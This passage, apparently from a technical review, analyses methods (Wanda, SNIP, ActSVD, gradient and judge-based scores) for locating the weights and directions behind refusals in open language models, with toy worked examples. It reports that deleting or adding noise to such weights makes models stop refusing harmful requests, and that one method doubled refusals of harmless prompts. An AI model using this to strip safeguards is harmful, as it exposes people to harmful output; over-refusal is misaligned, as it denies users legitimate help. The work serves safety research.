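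Outlier activations make this worse when the goal is to find refusal weights. Sun and colleagues wanted weights that multiply outliers to score highly, because earlier research had found that a model predicts text much worse without these activations. But if the same inputs are large on every kind of text, their weights will score highly whether or not the model is refusing.

Wei and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they deleted the weights with the highest Wanda scores on refusals, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing completely, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tasks offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four. Deleting the weights with the highest SNIP scores did similar damage, so taking the output into account does not solve the problem by itself.

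Experiments with different languages suggest a related weakness. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights from multilingual models using calibration text in seven languages. When they pruned an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with Wanda, its perplexity on Arabic was 30.1 with Arabic calibration text and 44.5 with English. But matching the calibration language to the task did not consistently improve performance on knowledge and reasoning questions. They conclude that current pruning methods preserve a language's dominant features but neglect subtler ones needed for reasoning. SparseGPT had the same limitation, so Wanda's simplifications are not the only cause. By analogy, Wanda scores computed on refusals might mostly reflect short, apologetic English, although Kurz and colleagues did not test refusals.

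Si and colleagues try to isolate one behaviour by dividing each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones. The factor |W_ij| appears in both scores, so it cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the toy layer, dividing the safety scores by the utility scores turns both rows into (0.33, 1, 2.83). The ratio measures how much more active each input is on one kind of text than the other, so every weight that multiplies the same input gets the same rating.

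That can still be enough to change behaviour. Si and colleagues' full method, which also searches over which components to prune, reduced Mistral-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. It also increased the model's refusals of harmless prompts from 22.7% to 46.0%, so the deleted weights were not specific to harmful answers.

Some later pruning scores restore information about the output. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients computed within one region of the model at a time, and *Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an objective that covers both a layer's inputs and its outputs and includes Wanda as a special case. Eswar and colleagues found that methods that trace a model's output back to its parts were two to four orders of magnitude more accurate at identifying whole rows that could be removed than scores based on activations or weight size alone.

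Using gradients doesn't guarantee better pruning, though. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its perplexity was 231 with SNIP and 7.26 with Wanda. Wei and colleagues still chose SNIP as their main method of finding safety-only weights because it did slightly better than Wanda in their early experiments.

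## Directions instead of single weights: activation-based SVD

SNIP and Wanda score weights one at a time, but refusal could depend on a pattern spread across many outputs in which no single weight matters much. Wei and colleagues therefore scored directions as well, using a method called ActSVD that applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to a layer's outputs. Another motivation was LoRA retraining, which changes a weight matrix along a few directions rather than at a few entries.

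### What SVD does

In the toy layer, the safety tokens produce the outputs (3, 4.5) and (2, 5). Plotted as points, both lie up and a little to the right of the origin. SVD finds the direction along which such points extend furthest, measured by the sum of their squared coordinates, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. With one column per token, the matrix of outputs Z becomes

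Z = σ_1·u_1·v_1ᵀ + σ_2·u_2·v_2ᵀ + …

Each u_i is a direction of length 1 in the output space, and each v_i gives the relative strength of that direction in each token's output. The singular value σ_i is the size of the term, and the terms are ordered from largest to smallest. The number of nonzero terms is the rank of the matrix. The squares σ_i² add up to the sum of the squared outputs, which Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, call the matrix's energy.

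For the safety tokens, the top direction is about (0.47, 0.88) and carries 57.6 of the total energy of 58.25, or 99%. The utility tokens produce the outputs (6, 1.5) and (1.5, 3). Their top direction is about (0.92, 0.38) and carries 89% of the energy.

### The algorithm

ActSVD takes four steps for each weight matrix W:

1. Run the calibration data through the model and collect the layer's inputs X at the response tokens, as for Wanda.
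2. Compute the outputs Z = WX and decompose them with SVD.
3. Keep the first r directions, u_1 to u_r, as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Form the new weight matrix Ŵ = UUᵀW.

Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps the part of an output that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. In the toy layer with r = 1, the rows of Ŵ are (0.64, 0.63, 0.93) and (1.22, 1.20, 1.77). The outputs for the two safety tokens are now (2.51, 4.76) and (2.50, 4.74), which are close to the original outputs but nearly identical to each other.

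The rank r has to be chosen. Wei and colleagues searched over many values, using the same ones for every matrix. Zhou and colleagues chose r separately for each matrix with an entropy-based rule. They computed −p_i·log p_i from each direction's share of the energy, p_i, and kept directions until the sum of these terms reached a set fraction of the total. This can give a very different r from keeping a set fraction of the energy. The top safety direction in the toy layer has 99% of the energy but only 18% of the entropy, so a 90% threshold would keep one direction under an energy rule and both under the entropy rule.

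### Why no other matrix of rank r does better

ActSVD's Ŵ is the best approximation of rank r or less to the layer's outputs on the calibration data. "Best" means that it minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖², the sum of squared changes in the outputs. The proof compares it with every possible competitor:

1. Take any matrix of rank r or less and multiply it by X. The product also has rank r or less, because multiplication can't create new independent directions. So no competitor can get closer to Z than the best rank-r approximation of Z itself.
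2. The Eckart–Young theorem, from 1936, identifies that approximation. It consists of the first r terms of the SVD, and its squared error is the sum of the σ_i² that it leaves out.
3. Those first r terms equal UUᵀZ. Projecting onto u_1 to u_r leaves the first r terms unchanged and removes all the others, since their directions are at right angles to the ones kept.
4. Because Z = WX, UUᵀZ is the same as (UUᵀW)X. The matrix UUᵀW therefore produces exactly the best possible outputs, and its own rank is at most r.

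In the toy layer, the squared error is σ_2² = 0.62. Wanda has no comparable guarantee when it deletes several weights, because the errors from different weights can interact. Directions avoid this problem because they are at right angles, so their squared errors add up. But the guarantee covers only this layer's outputs on these tokens, not whether the model still refuses.

### Why percentages of directions and weights don't compare

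Wei and colleagues call each removable component u_i·u_iᵀ·W of the weight matrix a "rank", although in ordinary mathematical usage a matrix's rank is a single number. Removing a component subtracts a column, u_i, times a row, u_iᵀW, and any such product has rank one. Removing k directions is therefore an update of rank at most k, which a LoRA adapter can implement.

The subtraction changes weight W_ab by the product of the column's entry a and the row's entry b, so it leaves a weight unchanged only if one of those entries is zero. Removing the top safety direction from the toy layer turns its rows into (1.36, 0.37, −0.43) and (−0.72, −0.20, 0.23). All six weights change, and three switch sign.

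Wei and colleagues report that about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks, are critical for safety in Llama-2 chat models. These percentages aren't directly comparable. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, 2.5% of the ranks is about 100 directions, and removing them generally changes every weight. Storing the update takes 100 columns and 100 rows, or 819,200 numbers, which is 4.9% of the size of the matrix. Conversely, deleting one weight from every row, each in a different column, changes only 0.02% of the weights, but the update has rank 4,096, the maximum.

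### Measuring how far two sets of directions overlap

Two sets of weights overlap where they share members. Two sets of directions may share no member and still be nearly parallel, so Wei and colleagues use a measure of subspace similarity from *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the retraining method:

φ = ‖U_Aᵀ·U_B‖² / min(r_A, r_B)

The columns of U_A and U_B are the two sets of directions, and r_A and r_B are the number of directions in each set. Each entry of U_Aᵀ·U_B is the cosine of the angle between a direction from one set and a direction from the other, and the numerator is the sum of the squared cosines. The result is 0 if every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and 1 if the two sets span the same space.

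With one direction in each set, φ is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The top safety and utility directions in the toy layer are about 40 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.77, so φ is about 0.59. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and gives its expected value for random directions as the number of directions in the larger set divided by the number of dimensions. The toy layer has two outputs, so the expected value is 0.5, and 0.59 is barely above chance. For 100 directions out of 4,096, the setting in which Wei and colleagues compare the attention and MLP layers, chance is about 0.024.

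The formula also counts all the chosen directions equally. A match between the two weakest directions raises φ as much as a match between the two strongest, even if the strongest carry a thousand times the energy.

### ASVD and Fisher-weighted SVD

ActSVD belongs to a family of methods for compressing models. Plain SVD decomposes W without using the data. *ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) first scales each column of W by the average size of its input, raised to an adjustable power. It then decomposes the scaled matrix, keeps the largest terms and undoes the scaling. Like Wanda, it accounts for the size of each input but not for which inputs are active together.

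Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, scale by gradients instead. Their method, Fisher-weighted SVD, squares the gradient of the loss for each weight and averages over the data, an estimate known as Fisher information. Ideally each weight would keep its own importance, but that version has no closed-form solution. They add up the values for all the weights that share an input, and scale by the square root of the sum. (They write matrices with one row per input, so their rows are the columns here.)

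If the scaling can be undone, the compressed matrix for all these methods can be written as UUᵀW. The methods differ only in the directions that go into U. The table shows their results on the toy safety tokens with r = 1 and ASVD's power set to 1. For Fisher-weighted SVD, we treat the tokens as separate refusals with the output gradients used earlier, (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

| Method | What it decomposes | Top direction | Squared output error |
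|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | W | (0.71, 0.71) | 5.63 |
| ASVD | W with columns scaled by input size | (0.28, 0.96) | 2.88 |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | W with columns scaled by gradients | (0.32, 0.95) | 2.06 |
| ActSVD | WX | (0.47, 0.88) | 0.62 |

ActSVD necessarily has the lowest error in the last column, because that is the error it minimises. It ties with *SVD-LLM* (2024), a compression method that decomposes WS, where S is a triangular matrix with SSᵀ = XXᵀ. WS and WX have the same singular values and output directions, so the two methods produce the same compressed matrix. Yuan and colleagues later added this choice of S as an option.

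Preserving task performance is a reasonable alternative to minimizing output error. When Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the ranks in BERT, an older language model, its average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9 with plain SVD and to 59.4 with their gradient scaling, before any retraining. Their version better preserved the parts needed for the tasks, though it did not reproduce the weights more closely. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) extends the idea by transforming the outputs as well as the inputs, using full matrices that account for correlations.

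### The largest outputs may have little to do with refusal

ActSVD ranks directions by energy, and most of a layer's energy can lie in directions that the model uses for all kinds of text. The toy layer's top safety direction also carries 57% of the energy of the utility outputs, so removing it would badly damage both safety and utility. The same seems to be true of Llama-2-7B-chat, since removing just the top safety direction from each matrix badly harms the model's general ability.

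One likely reason is that ActSVD doesn't subtract the average output before decomposing. The average of the two toy safety outputs is (2.5, 4.75), which points in almost exactly the same direction as u_1. A direction that a layer adds at nearly every token will therefore tend to rank first, even if it is unrelated to refusal. Zhou and colleagues standardise the outputs within each token, which stops a few tokens with large outputs from dominating, but a pattern common to all the tokens would remain.

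Zhou and colleagues nevertheless maintain that the safety directions are separate from general abilities. They repaired models that had lost their refusals during retraining by adding a "safety vector", the reverse of the weight changes caused by training on harmful answers, after projecting it onto ActSVD's directions. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model retrained to classify news, the refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 4% to 100%, while accuracy on the news task fell only from 0.86 to 0.85. The repair is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the directions, because the safety vector could have restored the refusals by itself, with the projection only removing part of it.

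Ponkshe and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from experiments on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the top directions of the weight changes from alignment training, then retrained the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than keeping a random part of equal energy. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect. The result doesn't directly refute ActSVD, which uses directions of outputs rather than of weight changes, but Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping representations.

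### The missing score based on the loss

Wei and colleagues score single weights in two ways, one based on a layer's output (Wanda) and one based on the model's loss (SNIP), but they score directions only by a layer's output. They cite several technical difficulties with a loss-based score for directions, such as the more advanced mathematics needed to differentiate through a projection like UUᵀ.

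The entries of U can't vary independently. Raising only the first entry of (0.47, 0.88) makes the direction longer than 1, so the second entry has to fall. With many directions, each must also stay at right angles to all the others. *Low-rank lottery tickets* (Schotthöfer, Zangrando and colleagues, 2022), which Wei and colleagues cite here, handles this by allowing only changes δU for which UᵀδU = 0, and derives equations for training under that restriction.

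But the restriction matters only for someone who wants to search for new directions using the loss. Scoring directions that SVD has already found is much easier, because each piece u_i·u_iᵀ·W can have its own switch, like a weight in SNIP. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, do this to compress models, on the grounds that output error does not directly capture the effect on the loss. Rewriting their first-order estimate in terms of output gradients g and outputs y gives

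change in loss from removing u ≈ −(sum over tokens of (u·g)·(u·y))

ActSVD uses only the second factor, squared. If the gradients were at right angles to the top direction at every token, this estimate would be zero for a direction with 99% of the energy. The estimate also has a sign. With the toy gradients, the sum is about 9.5 for the top safety direction and 1.0 for the other one. Both are positive, so removing either direction should lower the loss and make the refusals more likely. (A predicted drop of 9.5 is far too large for a straight-line estimate to be accurate, so only the sign is of any use.)

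It is hard to say how much a loss-based score would change the ranking. Hsu and colleagues split the singular values of BERT's weight matrices into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time. On a sentence-similarity task, removing the smallest tenth hurt performance about as much as removing the second-largest tenth. However, they used plain SVD, which ignores the inputs. *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) starts from SVD-LLM's decomposition, which has the same directions as ActSVD, and scores each singular value by a second-order estimate of the loss from removing it. With 60% of the parameters removed from OPT-6.7B, SVD-LLM had a perplexity of 53.2. Adjusting the remaining singular values to compensate lowered it to 23.8, and also using the loss-based score to choose which ones to remove lowered it only slightly further, to 23.4. So for general text, energy is a decent guide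 to which directions can be removed. Refusal is a harder case because a shift in the outputs with very little energy could decide between "I cannot" and "Sure".

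## Gradient attribution aimed at safety itself

A gradient can detect a shift that small because it tracks a weight's effect through to the model's output. SNIP takes the gradient of the loss on fixed refusals and multiplies it by the weight. Some researchers instead differentiate a quantity closer to the decision to refuse, and some multiply the gradient by a factor other than the weight or use the gradient alone.

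### The gradient alone

The simplest change is to drop the factor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Performance with Gradient-Based Parameter Selection*, introduced Gradient-Mask Tuning (GMT), which decides which weights to update when training a model on a new task. GMT averages each weight's gradient over several batches of data, takes the absolute value and updates only the weights with the highest scores:

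score of W_ij = |average of ∂L/∂W_ij|

Their derivation starts with the effect of deleting a weight and arrives at SNIP's product of weight and gradient. They then keep only the gradient, arguing that a large one usually means a large influence on the loss. That is a poor argument about deletion, since deleting a weight close to zero changes almost nothing even if its gradient is large. It makes more sense for training, because a gradient step moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the immediate drop in loss is proportional to the gradient squared.

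The benefit of choosing weights this way varied between models. On two mathematics tests, Llama-3-8B averaged 57.0 with GMT, 55.8 with a random selection of weights trained and 53.7 with all of them trained, so most of the gain came from training fewer weights. Mistral-7B averaged 53.6 with GMT, 49.9 with a random selection and 51.2 with all weights, so its gain depended on which weights were trained.

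Qi and colleagues computed GMT, which was not designed for safety, on AdvBench prompts as a comparison for their own score. One weakness is that raw gradients, like Wanda scores, depend on scale. If one MLP row grows tenfold and the next matrix compensates, the gradients in that row fall to a tenth.

### Adding up gradients along a path

SNIP goes wrong when the loss is flat around the current weight and steep further away. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by measuring the gradient at many points. The method takes a baseline x′, such as a black image or a zero embedding for text, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input x. The score of input i is

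(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

where F is the model's output. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Applying the same idea to the weight in the earlier one-decision model shows the difference. With a weight of 4, SNIP's score was only about a tenth of the real damage from deletion. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 4 gives the exact damage, 0.675. With two weights of 4, either of which is enough for refusal, SNIP gives each a score of about 0.001. Integrated gradients gives each about 0.35, half the damage from deleting both. Integrated gradients can therefore detect redundant parts that SNIP misses, at least when the integration path includes the point where both are deleted.

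In practice a computer approximates the integral by adding up a finite number of gradients. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Eswar and colleagues, who use the method to score neurons for refusal, take 16 steps from a zero baseline. In the one-decision model, 16 evenly spaced steps ending at the real weight give 0.616, which is 9% too low but far closer than SNIP. The choice of baseline is a more serious problem, since *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* describes it as an open research question. A path from zero passes through internal states that no real text produces, and the gradients there count as much as the others.

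Eswar and colleagues also use AttnLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with rules for attention. LRP starts with a number at the model's output and passes it backwards, dividing it among the contributions at each layer so that the total is conserved. In the simplest version, input j's share of output i is proportional to W_ij·x_j. For the first safety token in the toy layer, output 1 is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so two thirds of its relevance goes to input 1 and one third to input 3. AttnLRP needs one pass similar to a backward pass, while their integrated gradients method needs 16.

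For refusal, they apply both methods to a margin instead of a loss. At the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses the first word of its reply, they compare logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens:

margin = average logit of refusal openings − average logit of compliance openings

The lists contain the first tokens of up to 40 phrases each, such as "Unfortunately" and "Sure". The paper's formula takes the highest logit from each list, but its algorithm takes the average. The method avoids much of SNIP's problem with wording and covers the position that response-only Wanda leaves out.

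The result for each neuron is signed, and Eswar and colleagues keep only the negative part because they zero the rows that push towards compliance. They average this part separately over 64 harmful prompts and 64 matched harmless ones, convert each average to a percentile rank within its layer, and subtract the harmless rank from the harmful one. They then apply a penalty that lowers the scores of rows that matter for ordinary language.

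But the margin covers only the first token, and "I" can begin both "I must decline" and "I can help with that". Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier they use to count refusals also responds to typical refusal phrases. A model that had learned only to start its replies like refusals could therefore do well on both the score and the test.

### A judge instead of a fixed refusal

Qi and colleagues' score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), starts from whole replies. They define an expected safety value:

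S(θ) = average of s(y) over harmful prompts x and the model's replies y

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and s(y) is the probability that the reply is safe, according to a separate judge model. They estimate S by sampling prompts from AdvBench and having the model answer them. The main judge is Llama-Guard-3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta trained to classify harmful content.

The judge can accept any safe reply, not only a refusal in one fixed wording. The calculation also works on models that rarely refuse. Qi and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which complied with 55.1% of the harmful requests in one test set.

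The change of target is smaller than it looks, however. Suppose the judge gives every refusal a 1 and every other reply a 0. For a single prompt, S is then P, the probability that the model refuses in any wording, and

∂S/∂θ_i = P · ∂(log P)/∂θ_i

P is the same for every weight, so this gives the same ranking as the gradient of −log P. A signed average over the model's own refusals also estimates that gradient. With a perfect judge and unlimited samples, ESI would therefore differ from the SNIP calculation of Wei and colleagues mainly because it takes the absolute value after averaging and multiplies the gradient by a different factor. This follows from the formulas, but Qi and colleagues do not test it.

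With several prompts, using S instead of log P also changes how much each prompt counts. If s is the log-odds of refusing a prompt, the slope of log P with respect to s is 1 − P and the slope of P is P(1 − P). Prompts that the model almost always refuses contribute little to either gradient. Prompts that it almost always answers contribute a lot to the gradient of log P but little to the gradient of S, which depends mostly on borderline prompts. S is almost flat for a model that refuses nearly everything. In the one-decision model, the slope of S is 0.018 when the weight is 4 and 0.197 when the weight is 1.

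The scores may depend on how the judge defines safety. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, so it may well rate gibberish as safe, and a weight could then score highly because changing it makes the replies incoherent. Qi and colleagues repeated their experiments with a second judge, GPTfuzz. After they added noise to the top-scoring weights, the attack success rates under the two judges mostly differed by less than a point. The largest difference was 2.7 points, on Mixtral. However, the researchers compared only these rates, not the chosen weights. If refusal is redundant, the weights chosen with each judge could differ, yet adding noise to either set could do equal damage.

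### Getting a gradient through sampled words

The gradient of S is hard to calculate because the model writes by sampling tokens. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the sampled token the same but occasionally switches it to another. Since the text doesn't change gradually, a backward pass can't carry a gradient from the judge to the weights.

Qi and colleagues replace each sampled token with a blend of tokens, using a technique called the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. If l is the list of logits and g is a list of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, picking the token with the largest l + g is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. The relaxation replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth function:

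ỹ = softmax((l + g)/τ)

The softmax function turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how even the shares are. Suppose there are only two tokens, "I", with l + g = 2.3, and "Sure", with l + g = 0.9.

| Temperature | Shares of "I" and "Sure" | Rate at which the share of "I" grows with its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.11 |
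| 0.1 | 0.9999992 and 0.0000008 | 0.000008 |

At low temperature the blend is a faithful substitute for real tokens, as Qi and colleagues say, but its gradient nearly vanishes except where two tokens are almost tied. An exact tie at a temperature of 0.1 gives a gradient of 2.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few near-ties and needs many samples. At higher temperatures the gradient is steadier but biased, because it measures the judge's response to mixtures of words, which don't occur in real text. Qi and colleagues state neither the temperature nor the number of replies they sampled.

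Multiplying the judge's score for each ordinary reply by the gradient of that reply's log-probability avoids this bias, because the product equals the gradient of S on average. Reinforcement learning relies on the same identity. This method doesn't require a differentiable judge, but its estimates are often very noisy.

The blended tokens raise another problem, because the judge may use a different vocabulary from the model's. Qi and colleagues connect the two with a matrix M that has a 1 wherever a judge token and a model token decode to the same text, and 0s elsewhere. The full estimate is

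∂S/∂θ ≈ average over replies of (∂P_J/∂ỹ · M · ∂ỹ/∂θ)

where P_J is the judge's probability of "safe". If the model has a single token for "illegal" and the judge splits the word into "il" and "legal", the matrix finds no match. That token's share disappears from the judge's input, and no gradient passes through it. Llama 3 models share a vocabulary with Llama Guard, so they lose nothing, but Qwen and Mixtral models do not.

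### Three assumptions about how far a weight moves

To turn the gradient into a score, Qi and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion. If each weight changes by Δθ_i, then

change in S ≈ sum of ∂S/∂θ_i · Δθ_i

Δθ_i is not known in advance, so computing a score requires assuming a size for it. Raw gradient, SNIP and ESI use three different assumptions. They also differ in which function they differentiate, but the same expansion applies to the loss L.

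| Score | Assumed size of the change | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient (GMT) | The same for every weight | \|∂L/∂θ_i\| |
| SNIP | Proportional to the weight | \|θ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i\| |
| ESI | σ(θ_i), a standard deviation | \|σ(θ_i) · ∂S/∂θ_i\| |

Assuming equal changes to all weights suits interventions that nudge every weight equally, while assuming changes proportional to each weight suits deletion and percentage changes. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) show the percentage case in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* by proving that θ_i·∂L/∂θ_i is exactly the gradient of the loss with respect to log|θ_i|. A small change in log|θ_i| is a percentage change in θ_i.

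ESI's assumption is harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues describe the standard deviation σ(θ_i) as an estimate of how much a weight will vary during retraining, and they compute it "from the model checkpoint". A single checkpoint has only one value for each weight, so the standard deviation must come from a group of weights, such as a row, a matrix or a layer. Qi and colleagues don't specify the group in the main text or the appendices. Their stated aim is to account for different distributions across modules and layers, which suggests a matrix or something similar.

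If the group is a matrix, all its weights share the same σ, so they rank by the raw gradient of S, and σ affects only comparisons between matrices. In the toy layer, σ doesn't change the ranking because the standard deviation is 0.62 both for all six weights together and for each row. To isolate the effect of the factor, the table uses the loss for all three scores and averages the signed gradients of the two refusals before taking absolute values.

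| Factor | Row 1 scores | Row 2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 |
| The weight | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 4 |
| σ = 0.62 | 0.31, 0.31, 0 | 0.31, 0.31, 1.25 |

ESI ranks weights across the whole model, so σ affects how many of the top-ranked weights come from each matrix. Qi and colleagues' conclusions about which layers and modules hold the most safety weights therefore depend partly on a choice of σ that they do not report. Ranking within rows or matrices, as other refusal studies do, would make σ irrelevant.

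The choice also determines whether rescaling weights changes their ESI scores. Multiplying one row by ten and dividing the matching weights in the next matrix by ten leaves the model's output unchanged, but makes the row's gradients ten times smaller. If σ is computed for that row alone, it grows tenfold and the scores stay the same. If σ is computed for the whole matrix, it hardly changes, so the row's scores fall almost tenfold.

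The spread of a group's current values may not predict how far retraining will move them. Comparing a model's weights before and after retraining would measure this directly. Qi and colleagues retrain with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that most weights take steps of similar size, at least early on. Using the raw gradient assumes equal changes, which may be closer to the truth for that kind of training.

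### Ranking 70 billion weights

A ranking across the whole model needs a lot of memory. At two bytes each, the scores of a 70-billion-weight model would fill one of the 140 GB graphics cards that Qi and colleagues used. They avoid storing all the scores by working in three stages:

1. Estimate a threshold. They sample about 1% of the weights in each layer and find the score that marks off the top 1.5k% of the sample, where k% is the share they want in the end. For the top 1%, that means the top 1.5%.
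2. Filter layer by layer. They compute the scores for one layer, move those above the threshold to ordinary memory and clear the rest from the graphics card. About a billion candidates would remain from 70 billion weights.
3. Sort the candidates exactly and keep the top k%, in this case 700 million weights.

The final selection is exact as long as the estimated threshold is no higher than the true cutoff. The margin of 1.5 is more than enough to ensure this, because with 700 million sampled weights, chance would typically move a threshold meant for the top 1.5% by only about 0.0005 percentage points. Qi and colleagues say that the method can analyse models of more than 70 billion weights on a single card. However, it only reduces the memory needed for ranking, and the model, the judge and the backward pass still need memory too.

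### What the absolute value hides

ESI discards the sign of the gradient, as SNIP does. This is reasonable when choosing which weights to freeze during retraining, which is one way Qi and colleagues use ESI. The main evidence for ESI is that random noise in the top-scoring weights makes models much more likely to answer harmful prompts, but the missing sign makes this result harder to interpret. Under the first-order approximation, noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative should improve safety as often as it harms it, yet it raised the attack success rate in every model that Qi and colleagues tested. Something the approximation leaves out, such as curvature or interactions between weights, must explain why the noise consistently reduced safety. Weights with large gradients may also tend to have strong curvature, which would explain why ESI still finds weights that matter for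 safety.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, keep the sign. They score each activation a inside the MLP, which corresponds to one column of the down-projection matrix, with the formula

score = average over examples and tokens of max(0, −a · ∂L/∂a)

L is again the loss on a refusal. The score counts an activation only where setting it to zero should make the refusal less likely. If we treat the toy layer's inputs as these activations, removing input 3 should lower the loss by 5 at the first safety token and by 3 at the second. This should make refusals more likely, so Xie and colleagues' formula gives input 3 a score of zero. If we took absolute values, it would rank first.

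They rank these neurons across the whole model and switch off the top 8,000 while training the model to refuse harmful requests, so that the remaining neurons have to take over. Their formula removes negative values before averaging, so the score doesn't measure a neuron's net effect. A neuron that supports refusal at half the tokens and opposes it equally at the others still gets a positive score.

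### Weights that break the whole model

Datta and colleagues did not study safety. They computed weight-adjusted gradients (WAG), which are SNIP's product with the sign kept, on coding, mathematics and common-sense tasks:

WAG_i = −θ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i

They then set the most extreme weights to zero. In a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought performance on most of the tasks close to zero. With 8,000 weights zeroed, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered a word problem about Greg by repeating "Greg" over and over. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by size alone, rather than by the two combined, did not consistently cause a collapse, and the model still solved the Greg problem correctly.

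The sign of a WAG score predicts whether deleting the weight will raise the loss (positive) or lower it (negative), but zeroing the weights with the most negative scores badly damaged the models. On the word problem, this version of the Qwen model wrote fluently but divided the money among three people instead of four. The first-order prediction can therefore have the wrong sign for large changes, which is a problem for any signed score used to choose weights for deletion.

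A weight's high score on refusals may reflect how sensitive the model is to that weight in general. Datta and colleagues did not compute WAG on refusals, so their work doesn't show whether the same few thousand weights would score highest there. But the smallest set that Qi and colleagues test could easily contain them. It is 0.1% of the weights, which as a share of the model is 2,000 times larger than the set that disabled the Llama model.

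Qi and colleagues' evaluation partly guards against mistaking a broken model for an unsafe one. GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 5, and an attack counts as successful only if the reply scores 5, meaning that it fully carries out the harmful request, so gibberish would not count. But a model can still write coherent harmful answers after losing much of its ability in mathematics or coding, and for their noise experiments they report only attack success rates. To find out whether high-scoring weights serve refusal in particular, researchers also need to score the weights on ordinary tasks and compare the results.

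## Separating safety-only weights from weights the model needs for everything

Refusals are mostly ordinary language, so a weight that helps the model write any sentence can get as high an importance score on them as a weight that helps cause the refusal.

This probably explains why Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to chance level when Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores. They give the threshold as 0.01, presumably meaning the top 1% of each row, because 0.01% of a row of 4,096 weights is less than one weight. Removing only the top safety direction from each matrix had much the same effect, lowering average accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38. Results for Llama-2-13B-chat were similar.

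To find weights that matter for refusal and little else, researchers also score the weights on ordinary text and use that ranking to correct the refusal ranking.

### Set difference

For single weights, Wei and colleagues use a set difference. Let S^s(q) be the weights whose scores on the safety data fall in the top q% of their row, and S^u(p) the weights whose scores on the utility data fall in the top p% of their row. The safety-only set is

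S(p,q) = S^s(q) − S^u(p)

meaning every weight that belongs to S^s(q) but not to S^u(p). The toy layer shows what this does to Wanda scores if the safety set takes the top two weights in each row and the utility set takes the top one.

| | Safety set (score) | Utility set (score) | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | W_11 (2), W_13 (1.41) | W_11 (6) | W_13 |
| Row 2 | W_23 (5.66), W_22 (1) | W_23 (2) | W_22 |

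W_11 and W_23 have the highest safety scores in their rows. Ablating them changes the safety outputs by 62% of their energy and the utility outputs by 81%, so it damages ordinary text more than refusals. Ablating W_13 and W_22, which have lower safety scores in the same rows, changes the safety outputs by 5% and the utility outputs by 3%. This damages refusals more than ordinary text, but both effects are much smaller.

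A safety-only set can omit the weights that refusal depends on most, because the set difference uses only the weights' ranks. W_23's safety score is nearly three times its utility score, and deleting it alone would change the safety outputs by 55% of their energy. But W_23 ranks first in its row on both safety and utility text, so the method excludes it. The method keeps W_22, which scores 1 on both.

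Set difference finds only part of the mechanism. Orgad and colleagues, who use it to find weights behind harmful answers, claim only that the weights they find are necessary for the behaviour. Keeping those weights and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse, because producing a harmful answer also requires the weights for general language ability, which the subtraction removed from the set.

The size of a safety-only set shows how much the safety and utility rankings overlap. Wei and colleagues took the top 1% of weights by each ranking in Llama-2-7B-chat and removed the utility set from the safety set, which left 0.63% of the weights. So 37% of the safety set was also in the utility set, compared with the 1% expected if the rankings were unrelated. With larger sets, the overlap rose to about half. One likely reason is that safety and utility both rely on general language ability. Another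 is that both scores include the size of the weight, so a large weight tends to rank highly on any text.

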